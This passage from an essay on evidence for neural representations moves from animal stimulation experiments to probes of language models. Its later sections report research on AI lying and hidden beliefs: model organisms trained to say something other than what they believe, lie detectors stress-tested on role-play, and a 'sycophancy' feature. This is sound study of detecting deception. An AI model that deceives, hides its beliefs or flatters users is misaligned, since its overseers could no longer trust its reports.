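Salzman, Murasugi, Britten and Newsome used this arrangement in an experiment published in 1992. They showed monkeys a patch of dots, some of which moved together while the rest moved at random. The shared motion was either in the preferred direction of the cells near the electrode or in the opposite direction, and the monkey had to report which. On a random half of the trials, the researchers passed a weak current through the electrode while the dots were visible.

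Stimulation significantly changed the monkeys' choices in 89 of 139 experiments. In 86 of those 89, it made them choose the cells' preferred direction more often. If the effects were unrelated to the cells' preferences, we would expect only about half of them to go that way.

The researchers concluded that the activity of these cells is causally linked to judgements of motion. Chemical inactivation of MT also supports the link. Thomson and Piccinini report that it severely impairs monkeys' judgements of motion but leaves other visual discriminations intact. Neuroscientists often go further and say that MT represents the direction of motion.

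### Activating place cells in mice

Place cells for the same location aren't grouped together in the hippocampus, so an electrode can't easily stimulate only those cells. In 2020, Robinson and colleagues used light instead. Their mice ran along a virtual corridor and licked a spout at a particular place to get a reward. The researchers recorded many hippocampal cells at once through a microscope and identified those that fired near the rewarded place. They then used a laser to activate a small number of these cells while the mouse was elsewhere in the corridor.

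The mice tended to lick where Robinson and colleagues stimulated place cells for the rewarded location, as they normally did at that location itself. Stimulating cells for the start of the corridor didn't make them lick. Robinson and colleagues took the results as causal evidence that place cells support navigation and spatial memory. In representational terms, the stimulation made the mouse's brain represent the mouse as being at the rewarded location, so the mouse licked.

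This description goes slightly beyond the evidence. The cells fired near a place where the mouse expected a reward, so they might have represented "reward here" rather than the place itself. One could test this by moving the reward to another part of the corridor and checking whether the cells' activity moves with it.

### The fly's compass

The fruit fly has about 50 cells whose branches form a ring near the centre of its brain. Seelig and Jayaraman recorded the cells' activity in 2015 while flies walked on a ball inside a virtual-reality arena. At any moment, one part of the ring was much more active than the rest. This "bump" moved around the ring as the fly turned, so its position tracked the fly's heading. The bump followed visual landmarks when there were any, and in darkness it followed the fly's own movements. When the fly stood still in the dark, the bump persisted.

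In 2017, Kim and colleagues used light to create a second bump elsewhere on the ring. The original disappeared, and the new one persisted and moved as an ordinary bump would. This showed that the circuit maintains a single heading at a time, but not that the heading affects what the fly does.

Green and colleagues tested this in 2019. Their flies walked in a straight line for hundreds of body lengths, holding a fixed angle to a visual cue. The researchers briefly activated cells in one part of the ring, which rotated the bump although the fly hadn't turned. The flies slowed and turned in the direction that would bring the bump back to its earlier position. Green and colleagues proposed that the fly's brain compares its estimated heading with a goal and uses the difference to decide how to turn.

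### Four dimensions of evidence

*Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) proposes criteria for assessing claims like these. The revised version, *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2026), distinguishes sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality.

The first three concern the relation between a neural response *r*, the feature *s* that it may represent, and other features *n*:

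Sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

Specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

Invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s)

Sensitivity, specificity and invariance each run from 0 to 1. Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes. Specificity is the share of the variation in the response that the feature explains. Invariance is high if, once we know the feature, learning the other features adds little to what we know about the response.

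Suppose dots move up or down equally often, and a cell has four equally common firing rates, two for each direction. We can infer the direction perfectly from the response, so sensitivity is 1. But the response has 2 bits of entropy and only 1 bit concerns direction, so specificity is 0.5. Invariance to contrast is 0 if the image's contrast determines which of the two rates occurs, and 1 if random noise does. Specificity is the same in both cases, so we need invariance to tell whether the cell also responds to something else in the image.

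These scores depend on which features a researcher includes. Pohl and colleagues imagine someone looking for cells that represent the ripeness of apples, using a variety in which only the ripe ones are red. A cell that responds to redness will seem sensitive to ripeness. The researcher could discover the mistake by using a variety that can be green when ripe, so that colour and ripeness can be varied separately.

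The fourth dimension, functionality, requires that later processes get their information about the feature from this response. Correlations alone can't show this, because activity in an area that plays no part in the task can still correlate with both the stimulus and the animal's choice.

Some experiments reduce the problem by keeping the stimulus constant. In one that Pohl and colleagues describe, monkeys watched the flat projection of a rotating transparent cylinder, which can seem to turn either way because the image is equally consistent with both directions. Activity in the visual area MT predicted which direction the monkeys reported. The image can't be the common cause of the activity and the report, but some unrecorded part of the brain could still have driven both. Pohl and colleagues therefore regard direct interventions, such as stimulating MT, as particularly valuable.

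Sensitivity and functionality correspond roughly to Harding's criteria of information and use. Pohl and colleagues allow for misrepresentation, although it isn't one of the four dimensions. A person who confuses tree species may wrongly represent a tree as a beech, and such mistakes make the person's representations less sensitive to species. But these scores don't solve the problem of the cow at night, since the horse direction is more sensitive to "horse or cow at night" than to "horse". A researcher needs another reason to include one feature in the analysis and exclude the other.

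### Could a causal mediator explain the same results?

John Krakauer and William Ramsey think that Pohl and colleagues overstate the benefits of positing representations. According to Sprevak and Fallon, Krakauer and Ramsey argue that we can explain and predict just as much by calling the neural state a "causal mediator", meaning a link in the chain between stimulus and behaviour. The argument extends Ramsey's job description challenge from theories to experiments.

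Some cells in MT prefer upward motion. On the mediator account, upward motion makes these cells fire, and their firing makes the monkey more likely to choose "up". Stimulating them should therefore produce more "up" choices, and inactivating them should impair performance. Both predictions are correct, and we can derive them without attributing content to the cells.

The account can also predict the size of the effect. The figures below are invented, but they follow a standard curve for choices of this kind, on the assumption that the current has the same effect as making another 8% of the dots move up together.

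| Dots moving together | "Up" choices without current | "Up" choices with current |
|---|---|---|
| 16% down | 12% | 27% |
| 8% down | 27% | 50% |
| None | 50% | 73% |
| 8% up | 73% | 88% |
| 16% up | 88% | 95% |

Someone who favours representation and someone who favours mediation would use the same equation to describe the current's effect. The first might say that the current added evidence of upward motion, which the monkey weighed against the evidence from the dots, and the second would say that it added to the activity that upward motion normally causes.

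Changing how the monkey responds might separate the accounts. If the monkey learned to press a left-hand button for "up", the current should now produce more left-hand presses. The mediator account could explain this if training connects MT's output to whichever response earns a reward for upward motion, but not if the mediator is a fixed trigger for one eye movement. To make the right prediction, though, the account has to include what normally makes the cells fire, as well as what the cells do.

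In a more demanding test, Nichols and Newsome (2002) let monkeys report any direction. When the dots moved in one direction and the stimulated cells preferred a moderately different one, the monkeys often reported a direction in between. Later stages seem to combine the columns' activity in a way that depends on the directions the columns stand for. If each column simply triggered its own response, we would expect the monkeys to choose one of the two directions. We can again describe the combination as a weighted average of signals, but the mediator account now includes a mapping from columns to directions and an operation consistent with that mapping.

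Krakauer and Ramsey seem to be right about prediction. Everything we would predict from "these cells represent upward motion" also follows from a mediator account, if it is detailed enough. We could not predict the left-hand presses or the intermediate reports just from knowing that MT mediates between the dots and the choice. For a researcher, "represents upward motion" may be a convenient way of stating the more detailed account, which is close to what Egan says about the gloss.

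*Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024), a post on the Brains Blog, gives another reason to keep the word "representation". A sensory cell's activity has many causes, including the object in the environment, cells in the eye, and the cells between the eye and the sensory cell. Cognitive neuroscientists want to know how perception connects an animal to its surroundings, so the object best explains what interests them, and talk of representation singles it out. This is a good reason to mention the dots when explaining what MT does, but a mediator account can mention them too.

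Calling MT's activity a representation does add a standard of correctness. When the dots move down and the current makes the monkey answer "up", we can say that MT misrepresented the motion. On the mediator account, we can say only that MT was in a state that upward motion normally causes. The standard adds no new prediction about the monkey's choice, so the experiment can't show that we need it.

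Krakauer and Ramsey suggest a higher standard of evidence, which might depend on how higher-level computations "consume" the state. The intermediate reports seem relevant to this standard because they give evidence about the operation that uses MT's activity. The fly experiment may come closer to meeting it, because which way the fly turned depended on a comparison between the bump and a goal, so the same bump could lead to a left turn, a right turn or none at all. Whether such a comparison is enough depends on what Krakauer and Ramsey require of consumption. A determined sceptic could describe it as one more step in a causal chain.

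### Other grounds for positing representations

Kenneth Aizawa thinks the debate gives too much weight to correlations between cells and stimuli. In *The Evidence for Representations*, Aizawa argues that scientists also infer representations by abduction, which means accepting a hypothesis because it explains some evidence. In 1948 the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed that rats have "cognitive maps" because such maps would explain how the rats found their way around mazes. Tolman had no recordings from the cells involved. In 1971, 23 years later, O'Keefe and Dostrovsky reported cells that seemed to represent a rat's position and orientation.

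The behaviourist B. F. Skinner objected that we can always invent inner ideas with exactly the properties needed to explain behaviour. Aizawa replies that respected science uses the same kind of reasoning, citing Hodgkin and Huxley. They won a Nobel Prize for explaining how nerve cells produce electrical signals, and their explanation relied partly on things they inferred but couldn't observe.

The reply works against a general ban on unobservable causes, but it doesn't yet answer Krakauer and Ramsey, who offer a rival explanation of the same behaviour. Abduction, as Aizawa understands it, lacks the theory of how to choose between rivals that inference to the best explanation includes, so a map and a causal mediator could both qualify as explanations. Aizawa also leaves open what it means to "coordinate" a hypothesis based on behaviour with recordings from single cells. The history of place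 cells suggests that coordination can at least make a hypothesis more specific, since the recordings indicated where in the brain to look for the map and what to manipulate.

Daniel Burnston and Tomás Ryan object to the assumption that single neurons encode information in their firing and that this is fundamental to representation. According to Sprevak and Fallon's summary, Burnston and Ryan propose that positing a neural representation means positing a "latent structure" that governs the whole organism's behaviour. Such a structure could take many physical forms.

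On this view, the mouse's representation of the corridor might consist partly of connections between cells, which would persist when the mouse was asleep or elsewhere. Activating a few place cells would then affect licking because of connections that formed during training. This fits the experiment well, since activating the same cells would presumably not have caused licking in a mouse that had never received a reward there. It also explains how an animal can remember a place when no cell is firing for it.

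It is difficult to decide what counts as one structure. Mace notes in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* that neuroscientists often define vehicles loosely, as neurons, spikes, or electrical or chemical processes. If a vehicle can take almost any physical form, it is hard to say which intervention would test a claim about a particular representation. A researcher who changes the mouse's behaviour by altering some connections may have changed the representation of the corridor, or only the link between that representation and licking.

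Kevin Mitchell also rejects the attempt to match spikes with contents, and proposes starting with relations between an organism and its environment that matter to the organism, such as those that are good or bad for its survival. Evidence for representation would then come from research on adaptive behaviour, learning and evolution. This approach works for the mice, since the place where they licked mattered to them as a source of reward. It is less helpful for MT. Upward motion is neither good nor bad for a monkey in general, and it mattered in the experiment only because the researchers rewarded correct answers. What matters to the animal can explain why it uses information about motion, but doesn't seem specific enough to explain why one column stands for "up" and its neighbour for a slightly different direction.

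*Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience*, an article in The Transmitter on ideas that Mitchell developed with Potter, makes a stronger claim about causes. A neuron responds in the same way to many input patterns that differ in their details. The article concludes that neural vehicles are not the whole cause of what happens downstream, because patterns have their effects through what they mean to downstream neurons.

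Stimulating MT supports the premise. A regular train of electrical pulses must produce a very different pattern of spikes from moving dots, yet the monkeys' choices changed as if more dots had moved. But the conclusion seems too strong. If many patterns have the same effect, we can group them as one vehicle, as Egan does with the adder's voltages. The group explains the effect better than any single pattern does, but this doesn't show that the group's relation to upward motion is also a cause.

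### Have neuroscientists observed representations?

Thomson and Piccinini argue that neuroscientists no longer have to infer that neural representations exist, because they routinely observe and manipulate them. Representations are therefore as real as neurons, on their view. In the nineteenth century, scientists disagreed about whether nerve fibres formed a continuous network or consisted of separate cells, until better staining and microscopes settled the question. Thomson and Piccinini think that experiments have likewise settled whether neural representations exist.

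They combine information with function. A state represents that something is the case if the system has the function of producing it, and if the state carries information about that fact and can guide behaviour towards it. In practice they look for three things in a sensory signal:

- It carries information about something outside the system.
- Similar signals correspond systematically to similar external states.
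- The system uses the signals to guide behaviour.

MT meets all three. Its cells carry information about motion, neighbouring columns correspond to similar directions, and stimulation changes the monkeys' reports.

Thomson and Piccinini also discuss activity that no current stimulus drives directly. Each eye has a blind spot with no light receptors. Matsumoto and Komatsu recorded from the corresponding cells in the visual cortex of capuchin monkeys and found an orderly map of the missing region, which the brain apparently fills in from its edges. In experiments on memory, monkeys saw a brief cue, waited, and then looked towards where it had been. Many cells in the prefrontal cortex kept firing throughout the delay, which could last up to 40 seconds, with different cells firing for different locations. Researchers can't tell from this task alone whether the cells stored the cue's location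 or the planned eye movement, so they have designed variants in which the two differ.

These results are good evidence for the three criteria, but they don't directly show that a state has the relevant function, which Thomson and Piccinini's definition also requires. To say that MT has the function of tracking motion, we need an assumption about why the system exists or what counts as its working properly.

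Aizawa raises a related question about the word "observe". Scientists infer even a cell's firing rate from an electronic device, and they take a further step when they infer a representation from a correlation between that rate and a stimulus. In *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, Drayson separates Thomson and Piccinini's appeal to observation from their appeal to manipulation, and denies that either makes representations independent of theory. The appeal to manipulation seems stronger, since it would be odd to doubt that a group of cells exists if researchers can use it to change behaviour predictably. Krakauer and Ramsey don't doubt that the group exists. But researchers can stimulate a causal mediator just as easily as a representation, so the experiment establishes that there is a vehicle, but not that it has content.

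Facchin (2023), in *Neural representations unobserved*, argues that nobody has observed structural representations, the map-like states discussed earlier, in single neurons, in the brain's maps or in the space of its activity patterns. Some philosophers claim that neuroscience explains behaviour through mechanisms that include these representations as parts. Facchin replies that if they were parts of a mechanism, researchers should be able to observe them. If Facchin is right, those philosophers must give up their commitment to either mechanisms or representations.

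Facchin uses Paweł Gładziejewski's account, which sets four conditions for representation. The vehicle must match the structure of its target, and this match must guide the system's actions. The match must also be able to guide actions when the system has no direct contact with the target, and the system must be able to detect errors. These conditions are much stricter than Thomson and Piccinini's requirement of a systematic mapping, so both sides could accept the same recordings and still disagree about whether they show representations.

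The fly's compass looks like a promising counterexample. Positions around a ring of neurons correspond to headings, with neighbouring positions for neighbouring headings. The bump of activity on the ring guides turning and keeps working in the dark. Landmarks can also correct the bump. This might count as detecting an error, although the correction could happen without any separate state that registers a mistake.

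But the rotation experiment doesn't quite test the second condition. The ring's match with the headings isn't fixed in advance, because the same bump position can correspond to north in one fly and east in another. Rotating the bump by 90 degrees gives the fly the wrong heading, but the order of positions around the ring still mirrors the order of headings. To show that success depends on the match itself, a researcher would have to scramble the order of the positions and find that the fly then steered badly. The experiment does provide some indirect evidence that the fly uses the order, because its turns tended to restore the bump in the right direction around the ring, and which direction is right depends on how the positions are arranged.

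Facchin might also object that the ring has only one bump at a time, so it never shows several headings at once, whereas a street map shows several streets. Maley's view allows this, since a thermometer also shows only one temperature at a time. So whether anyone has observed a structural representation depends partly on how much of a structure must be present at once, which is unsettled.

### What changes when the system is a brain

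Researchers can record every unit in a network but not every cell in MT or the hippocampus, where an unrecorded cell may be the real cause of an effect. The fly's compass is an intermediate case. It is small enough for researchers to observe the whole population at once, and they have mapped much of its wiring with electron microscopes. They can therefore check a proposed mechanism against the actual connections, somewhat as Nanda and colleagues checked their "empty" direction against Othello-GPT's weights.

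Interventions on brains are also less precise. An electrode in MT excites an unknown number of cells, along with passing fibres. Many MT cells respond to depth as well as motion, and in other experiments stimulating MT changed monkeys' judgements of depth. This makes it hard to check Harding's control condition, that an edit should leave other properties alone. Activating place cells with light is more selective, but these cells connect to many others that nobody is recording.

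Researchers also can't run the same trial twice, with and without the current, so they have to compare averages. If stimulation raises the share of "up" choices from 50% to 60%, with 100 trials in each condition, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points. A real effect of this size could easily look like chance, so the 50 experiments in which Salzman and colleagues found no significant effect don't show that those sites had no influence.

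Theories that base content on function are easier to apply to brains than to language models. A monkey's visual system evolved in animals that had to deal with moving things, and a fly that loses its heading may not find its way, so it is reasonable to say that MT is for detecting motion and the ring is for keeping track of heading. It is still disputed whether training on text can give a language model's internal states functions that concern the world. But the details of an animal's evolutionary history are mostly lost, whereas researchers can sometimes check a network's training data. The monkeys in these experiments also practised judging dots for a reward, and the mice learned where to lick, so the behaviour that researchers measured depends on laboratory training as well as on evolution.

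## Evidence from new inputs, and the case of truth probes

If a direction in the animal-photograph network represents horses, it should be highly active for photographs of horses that weren't used to find it. A researcher who found the direction by training a probe on 2,000 photographs hasn't yet shown this. A linear probe for a yes-or-no label has 4,097 adjustable parameters in a layer of 4,096 units. That is normally enough to fit any labels for 2,000 photographs, even labels assigned by coin toss, so the probe may succeed on those photographs because of how it was fitted, even if the direction doesn't represent horses.

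Testing the probe on other photographs from the same collection rules out a chance fit. But if every horse in the collection stands in a field, the probe could still be detecting grass, so the researcher also needs photographs of horses in stables and cows on grass. Searches for causal variables have a similar weakness. Geiger and colleagues point out that it gets worse as the searches become more powerful, with the triviality theorem of Sutter and colleagues as the extreme case.

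A single failure on a new input doesn't refute a claim about content. If the direction is inactive for a horse in snow, the network may have misrepresented that horse, or the direction may never have represented horses. But if it is inactive for most horses away from grass and active for cows on grass, the whole pattern is what we would expect if the direction represented grass rather than horses. New inputs can therefore test a claim about content, but only against alternatives that predict different activity on those inputs.

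### Predicting when a model will be right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict when a language model would answer correctly. They mainly studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks: completing a sentence with the right name, judging prices, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and obeying an instruction not to reveal knowledge of Harry Potter. They first located causal variables using familiar prompts, then changed the prompts in ten ways that left the tasks the same but made the model less accurate.

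A typical price question is "Does the following item cost between $3 and $9? Item: $7." The proposed algorithm makes two comparisons and answers "yes" if both succeed:

answer = (lower bound < price) AND (price < upper bound)

Earlier research had found that language models solve the task this way. Huang and colleagues located the result of each comparison in the activations at the item's price. The result for the lower bound was in layers 8–10, and the result for the upper bound was in layers 11–12. The model was right 96% of the time on the familiar prompts, 91% with a different currency sign, and 80% with typos such as "b/t" for "between".

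Their main method, counterfactual simulation, uses swaps to check whether the model has made the comparisons on a new prompt. Suppose the new prompt asks whether a $5 item costs between $8 and $15, so the first comparison should fail. The researcher copies the activation for that comparison into the $7 prompt, which the model normally answers "yes". If the answer changes to "no", the model has apparently made the comparison correctly. If it stays "yes", something has gone wrong, and the model's answer to the new prompt is less trustworthy. The researcher repeats this with many familiar prompts and averages the results.

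A second method, value probing, trains a linear classifier to distinguish the possible values of a variable, and uses the classifier's confidence to predict whether the model will be right. The baselines were the probability the model gave its own words and a linear probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

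| Predictor for price questions | Familiar prompts | New currency sign |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence in its first words | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Probe on the located variables | 0.955 | 0.693 |
| Value probing | 0.888 | 0.777 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

On familiar prompts, the probes did best, and using the located causal variables made no difference. A researcher with only those prompts would have had no reason to prefer those variables. With a new currency sign, the last-token probe lost most of its predictive value, while counterfactual simulation lost little. The gap was smaller for typos, where the last-token probe scored 0.840 and value probing 0.870.

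Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes, and it improved the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods. When the names in the sentence task were in Chinese, it scored 0.997, against 0.767 for the model's confidence in its answer. It did less well on longer Harry Potter passages, scoring 0.860 against 0.931 for the model's confidence. The results also depend on how one reads the answers. A version that used only the probabilities of the first words scored just 0.624 on prices with the new sign.

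These results are good evidence that knowing what a state does can help predict behaviour in unfamiliar cases. But causal influence alone wasn't enough. Some states in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted accuracy poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly. Someone also has to propose the algorithm, and for the exam questions, which ranged from algebra to law, the known algorithm covered little more than choosing among the listed options. On familiar prompts of this kind, simulation predicted accuracy slightly less well than the model's own confidence did.

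The simplest version of the method can also miss misrepresentation, because it compares the results of the swaps with the model's own answer. If the model places a Chilean city in Peru, and the swaps make other prompts produce "Peru" too, the method will rate the answer as probably right. It is better at detecting a breakdown in the usual computation than a false premise in a computation that otherwise works normally.

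### The search for a truth direction

Anyone can check a price comparison without looking inside the model. It would be more useful to read from a model's activations whether it takes a statement to be true, particularly when we don't know the answer or suspect the model is lying.

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on a language model's activations for true and false statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". The probes were highly accurate on their data. Burns and colleagues had already tried to find truth using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Marks and Tegmark reported that a direction separated true statements from false ones.

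In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) report testing the first two methods on sentences containing "not", which Azaria and Mitchell's data had lacked. On a set of common facts, adding negations reduced accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. The probes failed even after some training on other negated sentences. Burns and colleagues' method was also fragile.

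Researchers have since disagreed about what causes these failures. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success on negated sentences depends more on the language model than on the type of probe, and sets out to compare Llama models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. The paper counts a probe as successful if the probe's AUC is above 0.5, meaning better than chance, which is a low standard for claiming to have found a truth direction.

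*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that the performance of truth probes depends heavily on the layer. Probes trained on simple affirmative statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they scored nearly every false one above nearly every true one. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked well on both affirmative and negated statements.

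An AUC near 0 means that the probe reliably tracks something other than truth. Early layers may encode whether the claim would be true without the "not". Let *a* be 1 if it would be true and −1 if it would be false, and let *n* be −1 if the sentence contains "not" and 1 otherwise.

| Sentence | a | n | Truth, a × n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rome is the capital of France | −1 | 1 | −1 |
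| Paris is not the capital of France | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Rome is not the capital of France | −1 | −1 | 1 |

A probe trained on the first two sentences can't distinguish *a* from truth. If it learns *a*, it will get the other two backwards. Similarly, in Othello-GPT, a disc's colour was the product of two quantities that the network encoded separately. A language model may have computed the corresponding product by its middle layers. The early layers might also encode something cruder than *a*, such as how often "Paris" and "capital of France" occur together. Either way, the early failures show that accuracy on affirmative sentences was poor evidence for a truth direction, not that models lack one.

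### Truth, common opinion, or the next thing said

Even a probe that handles negation might track something other than truth. A language model learns from what people write, so its activations might encode how likely people are to assert a statement. They might also encode what the model itself is about to say. Both correlate with truth on simple facts, because people usually say true things about such facts and the model usually says what people say. The table gives two cases in which the three differ.

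| Statement and setting | True? | Do people often say it? | Would the model say it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is the capital of France", with no special instructions | yes | yes | yes |
| "You can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon", for a model that corrects this myth | no | yes | no |
| "The Earth is round", for a model told to play a flat-Earther | yes | yes | no |

The second case separates common opinion from both truth and the model's next words, and the third separates truth from the model's next words. If a probe trained only on cases like the first gave a high score to the third but not the second, that would be some evidence that it tracks truth. The researcher would need many examples of each kind and a separate check that the model knows the facts.

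Decoding would still not show that the model uses the direction in this way. To test that, the researcher could have the model read "The bridge is closed", move the activation towards "false", and ask for a route across the river. If the direction marks what the model takes to be true, the route should now cross the bridge. If it only prepares the model's next assertion, the edit might stop the model from repeating the sentence but shouldn't change the route.

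Some rivals to truth are harder to exclude, such as Herrmann and Levinstein's examples "true and easy to verify online" and "accepted by the scientific community". Researchers can only label statements whose truth everybody accepts, so these properties match truth on almost any usable dataset. We can't test a probe on "humans have free will" or a prediction about the economy in 2050, although these are the sort of statements we would most like to know whether a model represents as true.

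Recent tests have used cases like the flat-Earther. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses, all reviewed by people, from three language models playing characters who deny established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. They tested whether eight existing probes would flag a falsehood that the character believes. Many failed, particularly at telling correct answers from incorrect ones given under the same character's instructions. That comparison matters because a probe that only detects role-play could still separate a conspiracy theorist's falsehoods from an ordinary assistant's true answers. The researchers call for training data in which truth isn't correlated with other properties such as role-play.

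A failure here has two possible explanations. The probe may have followed the character's opinions because it was never a truth probe. Or the model may process the false claims as true while playing the character, in which case the probe is reading the model accurately. To decide between these, we need another way to tell which claims the model processes as true.

Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tries to provide this with 13 "model organisms", language models trained to have a hidden belief that differs from what they say. Cooney checked for the beliefs in each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and confirmed that they carried over to new tasks. Four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, had already been tested on 31 models of up to a trillion parameters that were simply told to lie. In that test, the detectors worked better on more capable models.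 Both probes did much worse on the model organisms, as did a detector based on the probabilities of the model's words. Only a judge that read the chain of thought still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney notes that this is partly an artefact, since the checks favoured beliefs that show up in the chain of thought.

The drop seems to be a clear failure to generalise, and Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe. It is less clear what the probes failed to detect. A chain of thought can be an inaccurate account of what happens inside a model, so the written reasoning is strong evidence of a hidden belief but doesn't define one. But if the reasoning and the behaviour on new tasks both indicate the same belief, and the probe doesn't, the probe is the weaker evidence of what the model believes.

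### Standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a state is like a belief. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

- Accuracy: what we read from the state should mostly be true, for questions on which we would expect the model to know the answer.
- Coherence: the readings should fit together logically and shouldn't depend on phrasing. If the state gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.95, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.05.
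- Uniformity: the same method of reading should work across subjects. A direction that means "true" for cities but "false" for numbers would not qualify.
- Use: the state should help determine what the model does.

None of these standards is enough alone. Accuracy is too weak because the early probes were accurate on their own data but incoherent once negations appeared. Coherence is also too weak, because many properties besides truth behave logically. For example, "true in the Sherlock Holmes stories" applies to exactly one of "Holmes lives in Baker Street" and its negation. Use is not enough either, since a state could influence what a model writes without marking anything as true.

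Accuracy is the most disputable requirement, since a false belief is still a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein consider requiring instead that the state be reasonable given the model's training, but they reject this mainly because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should believe after training on much of the internet. They also want beliefs to help explain why models succeed, and true beliefs can do this better. They require accuracy only on well-chosen questions, much as someone learning an unknown language would start by assuming that its speakers are right about whether it is raining, not about monetary policy. Once a method works on such questions, researchers could use it to look for systematic false beliefs.

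That last step depends heavily on uniformity. Suppose a probe gives a high score to "this medicine is safe for children" and the medicine isn't safe. We can call this a false belief of the model only if we have reason to think the probe measures the same thing here as it did for the sentences about capitals and penguins. The results on negation, role-play and hidden beliefs all give reasons to doubt that existing probes do this.

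### From a state to a belief of the system

A state that met all four standards would still be a state of only part of the network. Herrmann and Levinstein think that finding an internal representation of truth would make it sensible to attribute beliefs to the model, but part of a system can represent something that the whole system doesn't believe. For example, in a familiar visual illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Someone who has measured the lines believes they are equal, even though their visual system still represents them as unequal. Similarly, a language model playing a flat-Earther could have one state that marks "the Earth is flat" as false and others that lead it to plan a voyage to the edge. To say what the model believes, we have to look at how these states together guide what it does.

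Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, divide the problem into representation and action. They argue that language models meet the main conditions philosophers have set for representation, because the models' internal states carry information about the world, affect behaviour, support sensible patterns of reasoning, match the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. Belief also requires stable dispositions to act, because nearly every theory explains beliefs and desires partly by the actions they produce. The way language models play games suggests they have such dispositions, but Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence inconclusive and leave open whether the models' outputs are stable enough to be best explained by goals.

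The argument for representation is somewhat weaker than the list suggests. Much of the evidence about information comes from Othello-GPT, for example, while the evidence about structure comes from studies of colour and direction in other models. It would be more convincing to show that a single state meets every condition. The caution about action seems right, because if a model's assertions change with each character it plays, they aren't evidence of one stable set of beliefs.

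Murray Shanahan has objected that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it achieves that goal. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, and we came to track the truth in some areas because doing so helped. The reply shows only that predicting text doesn't rule out belief, and Herrmann and Levinstein are open to the possibility that models have no beliefs.

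The failure of truth probes doesn't show that language models lack beliefs. On many theories, a system can have beliefs without any internal marker for truth. Decision theorists, for instance, infer a person's degrees of belief from their preferences between bets, without examining their brain. This method is difficult to apply to a language model, which can't receive winnings and may not care about money. That is one reason to examine the model's internal states instead.

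### Concepts and attitudes

Chalmers distinguishes finding the concepts a system uses from finding its propositional attitudes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Propositions, unlike concepts, can be true or false. An attitude is a way of relating to a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true, or supposing it for the sake of argument. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even when we know the proposition, it matters whether the system believes a war has started or aims to start one.

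Most work with sparse autoencoders looks for concepts, and some of the features it finds may not represent even those. Chalmers gives the example of a feature labelled "sycophancy", which is active when a model flatters its user. People can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the feature may correspond to a tendency in the model rather than to anything the model represents.

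Probes can detect propositions. Probes for Othello-GPT detect whether a particular disc is on a particular square, and Chalmers thinks the edits to the board strengthen the case that the network has an attitude with that content. Feng and colleagues used separate probes to identify names and countries, and another to determine which belonged together. They combined the outputs into propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". The method is limited to the kinds of names and relations that researchers chose in advance.

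With a truth probe, by contrast, the researcher would supply the proposition by writing a sentence, and the probe would indicate whether the model takes it to be true. Much of the probe's appeal is that a single direction could cover every proposition that someone can write down. However, the probe would find only beliefs that somebody thought to ask about. Chalmers's longer-term aim is "thought logging", a running list of a system's important attitudes, including unexpected ones.

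Goals are harder to identify, because researchers can't label them by looking up facts. Chalmers suggests that attitudes differ in how they guide action. On his account, roughly, a system wants something if it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. Suppose an AI system that controls a building represents "the front door is locked". If this is a belief, the system should unlock the door before letting a visitor in. If it is a goal, the system should lock the door whenever it finds it open. A probe might find the same content in both cases, so a researcher would have to change the state and see which behaviour follows.

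To avoid disputes about minds, Chalmers proposes "generalized" attitudes. Even a thermostat can have these, since it represents the current temperature and aims at another. Critics could say that attitudes this easy to have can't explain much. For many practical purposes, though, we need to know whether a state works as a goal or as a record of the facts, and we can investigate this without deciding whether the system really believes or wants anything.

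### What safety uses require

Some uses of probes need only a reliable signal. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) studies lie detection and defines a lie entirely by behaviour. A reply is a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. The study trains a separate probe for each of four models, then tests the probes on other types of lie. An auditor can measure how often such a probe is right without deciding whether the model has beliefs, just as Huang and colleagues could predict wrong answers without deciding that question.

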